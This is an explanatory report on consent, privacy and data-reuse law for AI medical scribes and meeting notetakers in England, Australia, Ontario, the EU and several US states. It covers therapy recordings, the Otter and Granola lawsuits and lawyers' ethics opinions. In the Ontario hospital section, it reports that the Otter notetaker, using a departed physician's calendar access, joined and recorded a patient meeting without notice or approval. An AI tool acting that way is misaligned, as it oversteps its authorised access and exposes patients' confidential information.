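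The warning put the burden on NHS staff. According to Essex LMC's *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026), the organisation or individual using a non-compliant product is liable for it. The committee drafted a letter for GPs to send to vendors, asking whether the vendors use patient data for "AI training, product improvement, or commercial purposes" and, if so, on what legal basis. Digital Health News' *BMA warns GPs on the ‘substantial’ risks of AI scribing tools* (2025) reported that the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, also advised GPs to carry out safety and data protection assessments.

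A GP would struggle to check the answers. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a survey of scribe products, found that 88 (73%) had a data protection statement, but vendors rarely made supporting evidence available.

In January 2026, NHS England published a registry of vendors that had declared that they comply with its standards. It began with 19 suppliers, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes* (2026), and had grown to 30 by July. GPs can find documents in the registry, but the vendors certify themselves. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* says that the organisation carries out only "preliminary completion checks" and does not endorse any vendor. A hospital still has to find out for itself whether a listed vendor trains on its recordings. Vendors must meet the standards even during pilots,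 which may last no more than four months.

In 2025, one of the standards required a scribe that summarised medical information to be registered as a medical device. According to NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), the medicines and devices regulator decided in July 2026 that some products that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices. The change does not affect what doctors must tell patients or what vendors may do with the data.

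### Where recording a patient is a crime in Australia

English law does not generally make it a crime to record a conversation you are taking part in. Australia leaves the matter to its states and territories. New South Wales, Western Australia, South Australia, Tasmania and the Australian Capital Territory generally require everyone in a private conversation to consent to its recording. Victoria, Queensland and the Northern Territory let a participant record it without telling the others.

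In New South Wales, the Surveillance Devices Act 2007 makes unlawful recording punishable by up to five years in prison. The main exception applies if all the "principal parties" consent, expressly or by implication. A principal party is anyone who speaks or is spoken to in the conversation, so a husband who answers the doctor's questions about his wife's symptoms has to consent too.

The Act also allows a recording with only one principal party's consent if it is not made to communicate the conversation to outsiders. This exception may not cover a doctor who forgot to ask the patient and argues that the recording was only for the notes, because an AI scribe normally sends the audio to an outside company, and the note may go to a specialist. Another exception covers recordings reasonably necessary to protect a participant's lawful interests. It might help someone who records a threat, but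 saving time on paperwork looks like a much weaker reason.

Victoria's Surveillance Devices Act 1999 lets doctors record their own conversations but prohibits them from passing on the recording without everyone's consent, unless an exception applies. Uploading the audio to a vendor is arguably passing it on. If so, a doctor could lawfully record a visit but would need consent before uploading the recording for the scribe to process. Queensland has a similar restriction but allows sharing with recipients who have enough of an interest in the conversation to make the sharing reasonable. A company hired to transcribe the visit might qualify.

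No court appears to have applied these laws to a scribe. The medical insurer Avant advises doctors to get consent each time they use one, so they do not need to work out whether an exception applies.

### The regulator's rule

A national professional rule makes the differences between states matter less in practice. The Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency (Ahpra) works with national boards to register and discipline doctors, nurses and other health professionals. It published guidance on AI on August 22, 2024, according to Panetta McGrath Lawyers' *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2024). The guidance applies the professions' existing codes of conduct to AI without creating a new law.

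Ahpra tells practitioners to inform patients about their use of AI and consider any concerns patients raise. For generative AI scribes, which need patients' personal data, it says practitioners will generally need patients' informed consent to use them and should ideally note the patient's response in the health record. A Melbourne doctor who secretly recorded a visit might not have broken the recording law but could still face a complaint to Ahpra.

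Lawyers and insurers have turned this into more detailed advice. *AI in notetaking*, by the law firm Barry Nilsson, advises practitioners to tell patients at least which tool they are using, what it does, and where it collects and stores the information. It also advises them to obtain and record consent at every consultation, and to take notes by hand if the patient refuses. The medical insurer MIPS also tells doctors to obtain consent before every consultation in which they use an AI scribe.

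Insurers and lawyers have an interest in caution, so their advice may go beyond what a disciplinary board would require. Still, an Australian patient whose doctor follows it would learn more than an English patient who hears the NHS script, which leaves out the product's name and where the recording goes. Judging by the New York study, the Australian patient might also be more likely to refuse.

### Reuse and sending recordings abroad

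Australia's federal Privacy Act covers private clinics of any size. A clinic that collects health information to treat a patient can generally use it for another purpose only if the patient consents, or if the patient would reasonably expect the new use and that use is directly related to the original purpose.

A 2025 article in the journal of the RACGP, the general practitioners' college, applied this to AI scribes. It concluded that a vendor could not use identifiable patient information for unrelated model training unless the patient specifically consented, the clinic drew the patient's attention beforehand to a privacy policy that explicitly described the training, or the information was sufficiently de-identified.

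Relying on the privacy policy looks doubtful. Pointing out the policy might lead the patient to expect the training, but it would not make the training directly related to the patient's care. A vendor could argue that correcting the scribe's errors at that clinic is directly related, but the argument is much weaker for training a product it plans to sell elsewhere.

As MIPS points out, de-identification may take the data outside the Act, so Australian patients have a gap in their protection similar to the one American patients have. A clinic can close this gap by contract. *Why AI scribes still need human oversight*, from the HPCA, the body that supports New South Wales's professional councils, tells practitioners to make sure their agreement "prohibits the secondary use of patient data without explicit consent". It would be safer for the agreement to state that the prohibition covers de-identified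 copies, since a vendor might not regard those as patient data.

Many scribe vendors use servers in other countries. Before a clinic discloses personal information to a company abroad, the Privacy Act requires it to take reasonable steps to ensure that the company will follow the Australian Privacy Principles. If the company breaches them, the clinic is generally liable. The clinic can avoid this if the patient agrees to the transfer after being told that these protections will not apply, but agreeing to the use of a scribe is not enough.

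Australia's national privacy regulator accepts that sending data to a cloud provider may not count as disclosure if the clinic keeps effective control of the data. A vendor that only writes the notes could meet that condition, but one that may also train its own models on the recordings would have trouble meeting it. New South Wales's health privacy law also restricts transfers of health information out of the state, even to Victoria.

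### The European Union and Ontario

The UK GDPR began as a copy of the EU's regulation, so a public hospital in the EU can usually rely on the same legal bases as an English one. But member states can add conditions for health data, and they have their own laws on recording. In Germany, recording someone's private speech without authority is a crime punishable by up to three years in prison, even if the person recording is part of the conversation. A German doctor therefore needs the patient's agreement to the recording, whatever legal basis the hospital uses for the data.

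The EU is also creating a separate system for reusing health data. From 2029, researchers and companies will be able to apply to public bodies for access under the European Health Data Space regulation, and training AI is one of the permitted purposes. Patients will be able to opt out. As in England, an outside body, rather than the hospital and its vendor, would decide whether a project could go ahead.

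Ontario's approach to recording is close to England's. The Canadian province's privacy commissioner has issued guidance on AI scribes under a health privacy law that holds the doctor or hospital responsible for patients' information even when a vendor handles it. The law allows implied consent for care only if the patient knows the purpose and knows they can refuse. The NHS script would not meet the second condition unless the patient had learned elsewhere that they could refuse. Vendors generally may not use the information for their own purposes. The commissioner has also dealt with a breach in which notetaking software recorded a hospital meeting with no patient present to refuse.

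### One visit under three laws

A man sees his doctor about migraines. The doctor says, "I'm using a tool that records our conversation to help me write my notes," and turns it on. The man says nothing about it and describes his symptoms. The vendor later uses the transcript to train a model for other clinics, a use nobody mentioned to him.

In England, the recording would probably be lawful. The doctor told the patient about it before starting, and his silence can count as implied consent if he had a real chance to refuse. The case would be weaker if neither the doctor nor the surgery's notices had told him he could refuse.

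In New South Wales, a court could also find that the man gave implied consent, because he knew about the recording and kept talking. The doctor would then have committed no crime. But Ahpra expects informed consent, and the doctor never asked for it, so the man would have grounds for a complaint.

In California, which requires everyone's consent, the doctor would have to argue that clear notice was enough. The recording is probably lawful, but a spoken "yes" would have avoided the dispute.

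His silence does not count as consent to the training in any of the three places, because he did not know about it. Whether the vendor needed his consent depends mostly on whether the transcript still identified him.

| | England | New South Wales | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording after he says nothing | Probably lawful | Probably lawful, but short of Ahpra's standard | Probably lawful, but open to challenge |
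| Training on a transcript that identifies him | Unlawful without explicit consent or section 251 approval | Probably unlawful without his consent | Probably unlawful without his written authorisation |
| Training on a de-identified transcript | Lawful if it is truly anonymous and the surgery allowed it | Probably lawful if properly de-identified and the contract allows it | Generally lawful if it meets HIPAA's standard and the contract allows it |

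The legal consequences in the three places would differ more if the doctor had not mentioned the scribe. In England, the man could complain to the surgery and the ICO, and might have a claim for breach of confidence, but the recording would probably not be a crime. In New South Wales, the doctor could face prosecution. In California, secret recording is also a crime, and the man could sue for damages under CIPA.

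## Recording in therapy and the Illinois consent law

When Molly Quinn's therapist suggested using an AI tool to take notes, Quinn asked to research it first. The 31-year-old librarian from Fayetteville, Arkansas, wanted to know whether her words would stay on the device or go to the cloud. Halfway through that session, she noticed that her therapist wasn't writing as usual and had propped up an iPad, and realised it was recording her. She froze, then kept talking. Afterwards she felt "completely violated", according to NPR's *Therapists are using AI to take notes*.

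Arkansas requires only one party to consent to a recording, so the therapist probably broke no recording law. She offered to stop using the tool, but Quinn no longer trusted her and found another therapist. A patient who leaves a doctor over an AI scribe can take the diagnosis and prescription to the next one, but Quinn had to start again after two years of telling her therapist things she had told nobody else.

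### What Kaiser's therapists objected to

Kaiser Permanente uses Abridge in mental health visits as well as medical ones. Kaiser requires therapists to get consent first, but several therapists say in The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) that patients do not learn how long Kaiser keeps the recordings, where it keeps them or who can access them. The therapists often could not explain this because Kaiser had not told them when they asked.

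Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a clinical social worker at Kaiser in Oakland, does not use the tool. She sits on a union bargaining committee and brought up patients' privacy in meetings with managers. She recalls them saying that Kaiser complied with the rules and that vetting the technology was not her job. Ligia Pacheco, who provides remote therapy to Kaiser patients in Southern California, said Kaiser also refused to tell her more. When a coworker of hers raised concerns, a supervisor replied that it was "unprofessional" to share personal beliefs about AI at work.

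Kaiser told the reporter that "No one is recorded without their knowledge and consent". It also said that it stores recordings for no more than 14 days and does not use the data it collects to train AI models. A therapist could tell a client this in one sentence, so it is hard to see why Kaiser's therapists did not have this information. It is also unclear whether Kaiser's statement about training covers de-identified copies that Abridge might make for itself, which Abridge's standard contract allows.

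Pacheco's experience as a patient does not quite fit Kaiser's statement. Her doctor told her about the app but did not ask her permission. She hesitated, then refused. The doctor stopped the recording but seemed uncomfortable, and Pacheco later changed doctors. If someone who works for Kaiser and knows the tool hesitates to refuse it, a new client in distress might well say nothing.

Marcucci-Morris also objects to the way Kaiser teaches its staff to introduce the scribe. Patients often hear that it will reduce their provider's burnout and leave more time for the provider's family, so they feel guilty about refusing. The claim may be true, but it puts particular pressure on therapy clients. Some people are in therapy because they cannot say no, and a client who depends on a therapist's good opinion may not want to risk losing it by refusing.

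The therapists may not have much choice either. Marcucci-Morris, a union steward, represents colleagues whom Kaiser is investigating for late notes, and she said managers often recommend Abridge as a way to avoid further discipline. A therapist who needs the scribe to keep their job will find it hard to present the choice to clients neutrally.

The Markup quotes three Kaiser social workers. All three have concerns, and one negotiates against the company. The article is therefore good evidence that these things happen at Kaiser, but it does not show how often.

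### When the conversation is the treatment

People in therapy talk about other people. A patient might mention a brother's drinking once in a medical visit, but in therapy might talk mainly about it for months, including what he did when drunk and what their mother knew. The brother will probably never learn that a company has processed all of this.

In couples therapy, both clients would need to agree to the recording, and if they later divorced, one might want to use the transcript as evidence against the other. Marisa Cohen, a couples and sex therapist in New York, told NPR that if a therapist misses an error in an AI-written note and someone later subpoenas the note, the error becomes part of the client's history.

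Leaked mental health records can do more damage than most other medical records. Nicole Alvarez, a technology policy analyst at the Center for American Progress, told The Markup that the stigma can affect people's jobs, child custody, immigration cases and security clearances.

Clients who fear this may hold back, as about a third of the patients in the New York study expected to do when discussing mental health. A doctor can still examine a patient who holds back and order a blood test, but a therapist has little to work with except what the client says and how they say it. Cohen thinks that even an unobtrusive tool can subtly change what clients disclose. If so, the therapist might not notice, because the note would cover everything the client said without showing what they left out.

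### Whether a transcript counts as psychotherapy notes

HIPAA treats most mental health records like other medical records. A therapist's progress note, with the diagnosis, symptoms and treatment plan, goes into the chart under the same rules as a doctor's note.

The exception is psychotherapy notes, in which a mental health professional documents or analyses what people said in a session. The scribe vendor Aduvera explains in *Managing HIPAA and Psychotherapy Notes with AI* that therapists must keep these notes separate from the rest of the medical and billing record. Another vendor, Twofold, also points out that therapists generally need the client's signed authorisation to disclose them. The notes get special protection partly because they are the therapist's own, and nobody else normally needs them.

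It is unclear whether an AI transcript qualifies as psychotherapy notes under HIPAA. The definition covers notes in any medium, and a transcript does document the conversation. But a mental health professional must record the notes, and a transcript is produced by software that the therapist switched on. It also contains none of the therapist's own reflections. Storage matters too, because the notes must be kept separate from the rest of the client's record. A transcript stored in the client's chart would therefore not qualify, but one kept in a separate system that only the therapist can open is more likely to.

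Whether a vendor may reuse a therapy transcript could depend on whether the transcript counts as psychotherapy notes under HIPAA. The law requires the client's authorisation for almost any use of these notes except the therapist's own use in treating that client, a stricter rule than it applies to other patient information. If the transcript qualified, the vendor would arguably need the client's signature before making a de-identified copy to train its models.

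If the transcript counted as psychotherapy notes, the client would also lose the right to get it under HIPAA, because HIPAA's right of access does not cover those notes. A client who wanted the transcript to check the therapist's account of a session, as Gail Raphael wanted to check her doctor's, could not use HIPAA to get it.

Secondary use is less of a concern when a vendor keeps less of the session. Berries, which sells a scribe for therapists, told NPR that it deletes audio immediately, stores transcripts on servers in the United States and does not train its models on sessions. Mentalyc promises on its *HIPAA-compliant AI therapy notes* page to delete the audio once the note is ready, but it keeps an anonymised transcript until the therapist deletes it. Removing names may not protect a client much, since 50 minutes of detail about her marriage could still identify her.

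### The case for a scribe in therapy

Therapists have the same reason as doctors to want a scribe, and many work alone with nobody to share the paperwork. Kym Tolson, who sees clients in Virginia online, told NPR that her notes used to take 15 to 20 minutes per client and now take about two. That would save a therapist with 25 weekly clients about five to seven and a half hours a week. Tolson is a paid consultant for Berries, whose tool she uses, so she is not neutral, but she also described the tool's faults, including that it sometimes invents things. She said she explains the recording to clients beforehand and tells them it is optional.

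Whether clients benefit from the hours a scribe saves depends on who gets them. Tolson works for herself and can use the time to rest. Marcucci-Morris described seeing "patient after patient" with barely enough time to go to the bathroom, and an employer could fill the saved time with more appointments.

Clients might benefit more directly if the therapist paid them closer attention. Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, studied this at a simulation centre in Dubai. Eight psychiatrists interviewed people trained to play patients with conditions such as schizophrenia and depression, first with their usual note-taking and then with an AI scribe. The researchers then held one focus group with the psychiatrists and another with four of the simulated patients.

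Both groups preferred the scribe. One simulated patient, playing someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder, picked at a dress during the consultations. The psychiatrists noticed this immediately with the scribe but took longer when typing. Several psychiatrists felt freer with the scribe, and one had time to ask about past trauma. Another thought it made no difference to how much empathy they showed.

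The scribe consultations always came second, after the psychiatrists had gained some practice with the scenarios, so the scribe may account for only part of the improvement. The simulated patients also had no secrets of their own to reveal, so they could judge whether a psychiatrist was paying attention but not whether a real patient would have talked as freely.

Only two of the eight psychiatrists said they had asked permission to record. The others may have thought it unnecessary in a simulation, but the low number suggests that asking was not yet a habit. Bokhari and colleagues point out that some psychiatric patients cannot always give valid consent. They cite research in which about half of patients hospitalized with acute schizophrenia had some impairment in their ability to make decisions. That ability can change during an appointment, so a patient who agreed at the start might not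 be able to reconsider later.

AI scribe notes may also suit therapy less well than medicine. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, physicians and psychologists reported that the scribe helped them stay attentive, but that its notes did not adequately cover the psychological and social sides of a patient's condition, which make up most of a therapy note.

There seems to be very little research on AI scribes with real therapy clients. NPR cites a YouGov survey in which only about 11% of Americans were open to using AI for mental health care. That doesn't measure attitudes to scribes, since someone who would never confide in a chatbot might not mind AI writing up the notes.

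### What the Illinois law requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect on August 1, 2025. It bans AI from providing therapy and sets rules for therapists who use AI to help with their records. If the therapist records or transcribes the session, they must first tell the client in writing that they will use AI and for what specific purpose, and then get the client's consent.

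The consent rule covers transcription as well as recording, so a therapist still needs consent when using a vendor that never stores audio. The rule does not apply when a therapist writes a few lines from memory after the session and has AI turn them into a note.

Illinois already prohibited people from secretly recording a private conversation without everyone's consent. The new law requires the client's consent even when the recording isn't secret. Consent must be a "clear, explicit affirmative act" that expresses an informed, voluntary and specific written agreement. The agreement can be electronic, and the client can revoke consent. In Illinois, Quinn's therapist could not have started recording while Quinn was still thinking about it, and continuing to talk would not have counted as consent.

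The law also excludes from consent some things that companies often treat as agreement: closing or hovering over a notice on a screen, accepting "a general or broad terms of use agreement" that describes AI along with unrelated information, and any agreement obtained by deception.

This last exclusion rules out a convenient way of getting consent. Emora Health's *Using the AI Scribe*, a help page for the company's therapists, tells them that the scribe comes on automatically in video sessions and that "Clients already consent in their Client Services Agreement." An Illinois therapist probably could not rely on such an agreement if it also covered matters like fees and cancellations. A client has to sign it to get any therapy, so the signature does not show that the client decided anything about AI, or even noticed the sentence about it.

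A separate form is better evidence of a decision, but people sign those without reading them too. Illinois does not require therapists to talk to clients about a recording, though Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told NPR that they should always do so.

The notice also does not have to include most of what the Kaiser therapists wanted to know, including the vendor's name, how long the vendor keeps the transcript, and whether the vendor trains models on it. A client who agreed to AI for the specific purpose of writing notes has arguably not agreed to model training. But the Act does not mention de-identified data, and for disclosure it mostly refers to the state's existing law on mental health records.

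The Act does not cover physicians, including psychiatrists. If someone sees a social worker for therapy and a psychiatrist for medication, only the social worker would have to give them written notice, even if both used the same scribe and heard the same story.

The Act also prohibits therapists from allowing AI to "detect emotions or mental states", which a scribe could do without the therapist intending it. In the Dubai study, the scribe described a patient's mood as euphoric when it was not. An Illinois psychologist whose scribe inferred moods from the conversation might break the law even if the client had signed the form and the description was accurate.

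The state's professional licensing department can investigate violations and, after a hearing, impose penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, depending partly on the harm. The money goes to the department. Unlike California's recording law, the Act does not give clients a right to sue for damages.

### Colorado, Maine and the California veto

Five more states passed laws on AI in therapy in 2026, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). The laws were mainly a response to chatbots, but some also regulate scribes. Colorado's *House Bill 26-1195*, which took effect in August, requires therapists to give clients the same two pieces of information as in Illinois, in writing and in advance. Maine's law, in force since July, also requires the written notice to explain how the tool collects and processes data, according to the law firm Orrick.

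A psychologist who opposed Maine's bill argued that her profession's ethics code made it unnecessary and that restricting AI could worsen staff shortages, the Sun Journal reported. Her argument is stronger against limits on what AI may do than against the consent rule, which a therapist can meet with one form and a short conversation.

In California, therapists' associations sponsored a similar bill, SB 903. It passed the Senate 40–0 and the Assembly 74–1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), but the governor vetoed it on September 30. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) attributes the veto to the breadth of the bill's restrictions, including a requirement that professionals directly approve routine screening decisions. The bill's consent rule does not seem to have been the reason for the veto.

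California's SB 903 would have stated that clients who refuse a recording keep their right to care, which the Illinois law does not. The July version allowed spoken consent as long as the therapist documented it. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses most of the state's therapists, wanted written consent instead because it would leave a clear record if anyone complained. According to its *Bill Analysis* (2026), the board had already received a complaint from someone who had declined AI notes but whose therapist used AI to write them anyway.

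## Otter: notetaking software in hospital meetings and lawyers' calls

On September 23, 2024, doctors at an Ontario hospital met by video to discuss patients with liver disease. Otter, an AI notetaker, joined the meeting through the account of a physician who had left the hospital 15 months earlier. It recorded the discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary, with access to the transcript, to the people on the invitation.

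An AI notetaker does roughly the same job in an online meeting as an AI scribe does in a medical visit. A doctor or therapist who uses a scribe decides when to record and can ask the patient first. But any participant with an account can bring a notetaker to an online meeting, and the others may not know what the company that makes it does with the recording. In the Ontario case, the account holder did not attend the meeting.

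### How Otter got into the hospital's meeting

The fullest account is the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter to the hospital. A physician left the hospital in June 2023, but the meeting's organiser never took him off the invitation. He had signed up with his personal email address, against hospital policy, so the invitation stayed in his private calendar. In September 2024 he installed Otter on his own device. Otter found the meeting link in his calendar, joined the meeting without notice and recorded it.

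Nobody seems to have decided to record these patients. The law professor Scassa, in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, writes that the physician had given Otter access to his calendar but had stopped attending the meetings when he left the hospital. Canada's criminal law allows a recording if one participant consents, but none of the doctors in the meeting had consented, and the physician was not a participant. The lack of consent does not make him guilty of a crime, because the offence requires knowingly intercepting a conversation.

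The transcript contained the patients' names, diagnoses and treatment. Ontario law generally lets doctors discuss a patient's care with each other without asking for consent each time, but the hospital had not approved Otter for any use. The patients were not in the meeting, so they could not have noticed an unfamiliar name on the screen and objected.

### What happened to the copies

The hospital told all 65 people on the recipient list to delete the email. Fifty-three confirmed that they had deleted it or never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital, so the physician was probably not the only former staff member still on the list.

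Otter's copy of the recording was harder to deal with. The hospital told the physician to ask Otter to delete it, but he did not respond, and the hospital did not ask Otter directly. Thirteen months after the meeting, the commissioner's office was still telling the hospital to ask Otter to delete the recording. The hospital was legally responsible for the patients' information, but the physician was Otter's customer.

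Otter might also have used the transcript for training. Its privacy policy of September 1, 2024, three weeks before the meeting, stated that the company trained its technology on transcripts that "may contain Personal Information". The commissioner's letter does not establish whether Otter trained on this one. If it did, deleting the transcript now would not undo the training.

The hospital reported the breach to the commissioner on December 17, twelve weeks after the meeting, and wrote to five of the patients the same day. The other two had died. The hospital sent the letter to one patient's estate trustee. It could find no trustee for the other, so it put the letter in that patient's electronic health record, where the family may never see it.

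The commissioner's office recommended further steps but did not order them, and it asked for a progress report by January 27, 2026. Besides contacting Otter, the hospital was to:

- delete the email from the hospital accounts of the 12 people who had not replied, and follow up with any who had received it at an outside address
- have its privacy office contact the company directly after any similar breach
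- check that departing staff lose access to everything, including calendar invitations
- make the host of any online meeting about patients approve each participant from a virtual lobby.

The meeting lobby would probably do more to prevent a repeat than the hospital's existing firewall. The firewall stops people from using Otter on the hospital's premises, but this recording came through the account of someone outside. A host admitting dozens of colleagues in a hurry could still let in a notetaker under a familiar name, so the hospital also tells staff in its new policy to check the participant list before they discuss patients.

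### The lawsuit by people without accounts

Justin Brewer, a Californian without an Otter account, joined a Zoom meeting in February 2025 in which another participant was using Otter. In *Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025), the complaint he filed that August, he alleges that the company recorded him without his consent and used his words to train its speech recognition. He says he had no reason to suspect that Otter itself, rather than the account holder, would obtain and keep them. The complaint does not make clear whether he saw the notetaker in the meeting. Even if he did, he could have thought it was another participant's way of keeping notes.

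Brewer's lawyers describe how Otter asks for permission to join and record a call. Suppose Ana hosts a call with five other people, including Ben, who uses Otter. If Ana has no Otter account, the notetaker asks her for permission but does not ask the remaining four. If she has linked an Otter account to Zoom, it may join without asking anyone. Otter can email participants before a meeting, but that setting is off by default. Once recording starts, only the host can turn the notetaker off.

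The complaint contrasts this with a rival, Read.ai, which lets anyone in the meeting stop the recording, with or without an account. This is still an opt-out, and a junior employee might hesitate to use it against a manager. One objection could also take the transcript away from a deaf colleague who depends on it.

In its privacy policy, Otter tells account holders to "make sure you have the necessary permissions" from co-workers, friends and other third parties. An account holder could respond by asking colleagues whether they minded a transcript. To get their consent to the use of their conversations for AI training as well, the account holder would have to find the relevant part of the policy and explain it. ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) notes that a reader has to combine two passages to learn how long Otter may keep the data. One allows Otter to store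 it for as long as its purposes require, and the other includes AI training among those purposes.

Otter promises in its policy to get "explicit permission" before people at the company manually review a recording. The policy gives the example of a user who rates the quality of a transcript and ticks a box. One person could therefore permit the review of a recording that includes everyone else's voice.

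### Otter's defence and the August 2026 ruling

The court combined Brewer's case with three others. In one of those, two plaintiffs accused Otter of collecting voiceprints without written consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Otter.ai Handed BIPA Class Suit Over Voice Print Collection* (2025). The combined complaint alleges that Otter uses voiceprints to recognise the same speaker from one meeting to the next. If so, Otter could build a record of someone who has never opened an account.

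Otter replied that it works at the direction of the account holder or host and so cannot be an outside eavesdropper. It also argued that the plaintiffs had suffered no concrete injury. Miller's *Otter.ai faces skeptical US judge in bid to dismiss privacy litigation* (2026) reported that Judge Eumi Lee was "not persuaded" by the injury argument at a hearing. On August 13, 2026, she let the main claims proceed, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026).

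The court found only that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper, as Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) overstates the ruling by describing it as a holding that Otter was one. The plaintiffs allege that Otter already uses conversations to develop its own products, so they may not need the capability test from the pizza-order case, under which the ability to reuse a call is enough.

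The claims differ in whose permission would protect Otter.

| Claim | Whose permission counts | Outcome in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Wiretap Act | Any one participant, unless the purpose is a crime or tort | Proceeds |
| CIPA, eavesdropping | Every participant | Proceeds |
| Illinois biometric privacy law | The person whose voiceprint it is, in writing | Proceeds |
| Invasion of privacy | The person whose privacy is at stake | Proceeds for one plaintiff |
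| Computer access laws | Whoever controls the computer | Dismissed, may be amended |

The account holder's consent could defeat only the federal wiretapping claim, and the plaintiffs argue that Otter loses even that defense because it recorded for a wrongful purpose. According to O'Connell's column for wealth management firms, *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*, the judge found this theory plausible. It fits Otter better than it fits a doctor who uses a scribe, because the plaintiffs say Otter wanted the conversations for itself.

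The invasion of privacy claims survived only for a plaintiff who had described a call with a medical provider. Others had called their conversations "sensitive" without saying what they were about. This is awkward for plaintiffs, who have to reveal something about a conversation in a public document to show that it was private. The seven patients in Ontario could easily show that the discussion of their cases was confidential, but they did not take part in it, and laws on recording mainly protect the people who take part in a conversation.

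The plaintiffs may amend most of the claims they lost, and no court appears to have ruled yet on whether Otter broke the law. People who use notetakers also face legal risk. O'Connell warns that a client could sue a financial adviser's firm directly over an undisclosed recording, for the same damages per violation.

### Notetakers that other people can't see

Otter appears in the list of participants, but a competitor, Granola, captures audio directly from its user's microphone and speakers, so nothing joins the call. According to Bleicher and Landis, the plaintiff in *Chamberlain v. Granola*, filed in July 2026, alleges that the company advertises this as an advantage. Granola can post a message in the meeting chat or put a watermark on the user's video, but the user has to turn these features on.

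On some subscription plans, Granola also allegedly uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models unless the customer opts out. The other people in the meeting have no account, so they cannot opt out themselves. They are protected only if the customer tells them about the software and changes the default.

Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies* considers Granola's position on notice worse than Otter's. A participant who sees a notetaker and keeps talking has arguably accepted a transcript, but one who sees no notetaker has not. The two companies' positions are closer on model training, because a name in the participant list does not tell anyone how the recording will be used. Morrison Foerster's *Wiretapping Theories Reach AI Notetakers* advises vendors to show a banner when the tool joins, explain how they will use the audio and link to a privacy policy.

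A recording can also help someone who had no control over it. Lindsay Waninger, a scientist, lost her job at an engineering company in February 2025 during an online meeting that the notetaker Fireflies was recording. Clifford Chance reports that her colleagues kept talking after she left, and that Fireflies then sent her the transcript, in which one colleague hoped her replacement would be "a relatively strapping young man". She sued for sex discrimination in August 2026. Her colleagues may have agreed to the recording without considering that it would continue after she left, much as the Ontario doctors did not expect an email to 65 people.

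### When a lawyer records a client

A New York lawyer may legally record a call with a client without telling them, because New York is a one-party consent state. But in Formal Opinion 2025-6, issued in December 2025, the New York City Bar Association concluded that the profession's own rules require lawyers to get the client's consent before using AI to record, transcribe or summarise a conversation. Lawyers must also check the result for accuracy and keep it confidential, according to Ezel's *NYC Bar Formal Opinion 2025-6* (2025).

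The bar association built on an older ethical rule against secretly recording clients. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Ethical Ramifications of Using AI in Attorney Client Conversations* points out that the earlier opinions concerned machines that only recorded what people said, while AI may also draw inferences from it.

The American Bar Association had already addressed a different risk in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. The opinion covers generative AI in general, including "self-learning" tools, which learn from what lawyers enter into them. Suppose a lawyer uses such a tool on a call about a client's secret merger. Months later, a colleague who represents a competitor asks the tool to draft a letter, and details of the merger appear in it. The passage in Zuva's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* shows that the association saw this danger even in a tool used only by one firm's lawyers.

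The ABA's ethics opinion on generative AI requires lawyers to get the client's informed consent before they enter confidential information into a self-learning tool, though Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* presents consent as a recommendation. The lawyer has to explain why they want to use the tool, what kinds of information it will receive, how others might use that information against the client, and how the client would benefit.

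According to a passage quoted in Clear Guidance Partners' *ABA Formal Opinion 512*, "merely adding general, boiler-plate provisions to engagement letters" (the contracts clients sign when hiring a lawyer) is not enough. Illinois takes a similar view of therapists who include AI use in their general terms.

Lawyers will probably be tempted to use a standard clause anyway. MyShingle's *NYSBA Weighs In on AI Call Recording* (2025), a post for lawyers in small firms, offers a sample clause for engagement letters. A clause that names the tool and explains the recording might satisfy the New York City Bar. If the tool also learns from the calls, as Otter's privacy policy indicates, the lawyer would have to explain that risk too.

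Both opinions are advisory and concentrate on the client, but calls often include other people, such as a witness or the other side's lawyer. A client can accept a risk to their own secrets, but not on behalf of a witness who describes her medical history. In an all-party consent state, the lawyer would also need the witness's agreement to the recording.

Even a client who agrees to be recorded may say less. 2Civility, a website on professionalism for Illinois lawyers, warns that clients may leave out sensitive details that are crucial to the case. Lawyers may also be less willing to think aloud or admit a weakness in the case. Patients in the New York hospital study also expected to hold back, but the doctor had no comparable reason to do so.

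### The risk to legal privilege

Attorney-client privilege lets a client refuse to disclose confidential conversations with a lawyer about legal advice, even to a court. The client can lose this privilege by sharing the conversation with an outsider. Clifford Chance warns that a notetaker's terms may give the provider and its suppliers access to transcripts.

A vendor's access does not automatically destroy attorney-client privilege. Courts have long accepted that interpreters and secretaries can hear privileged conversations, and lawyers keep their email on other companies' servers. A vendor that only produces a transcript, under a contract that keeps it confidential, looks much like a secretary. The comparison is harder to make for a vendor that keeps the transcript to improve its own product.

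A vendor's terms can affect whether privilege protects a conversation. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York held that privilege did not protect a defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's Claude about his case. One reason was that no lawyer had taken part. Another was that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to use and disclose what he typed. The first reason would not apply to a recorded call with a lawyer, but the second might if the notetaker had similar terms.

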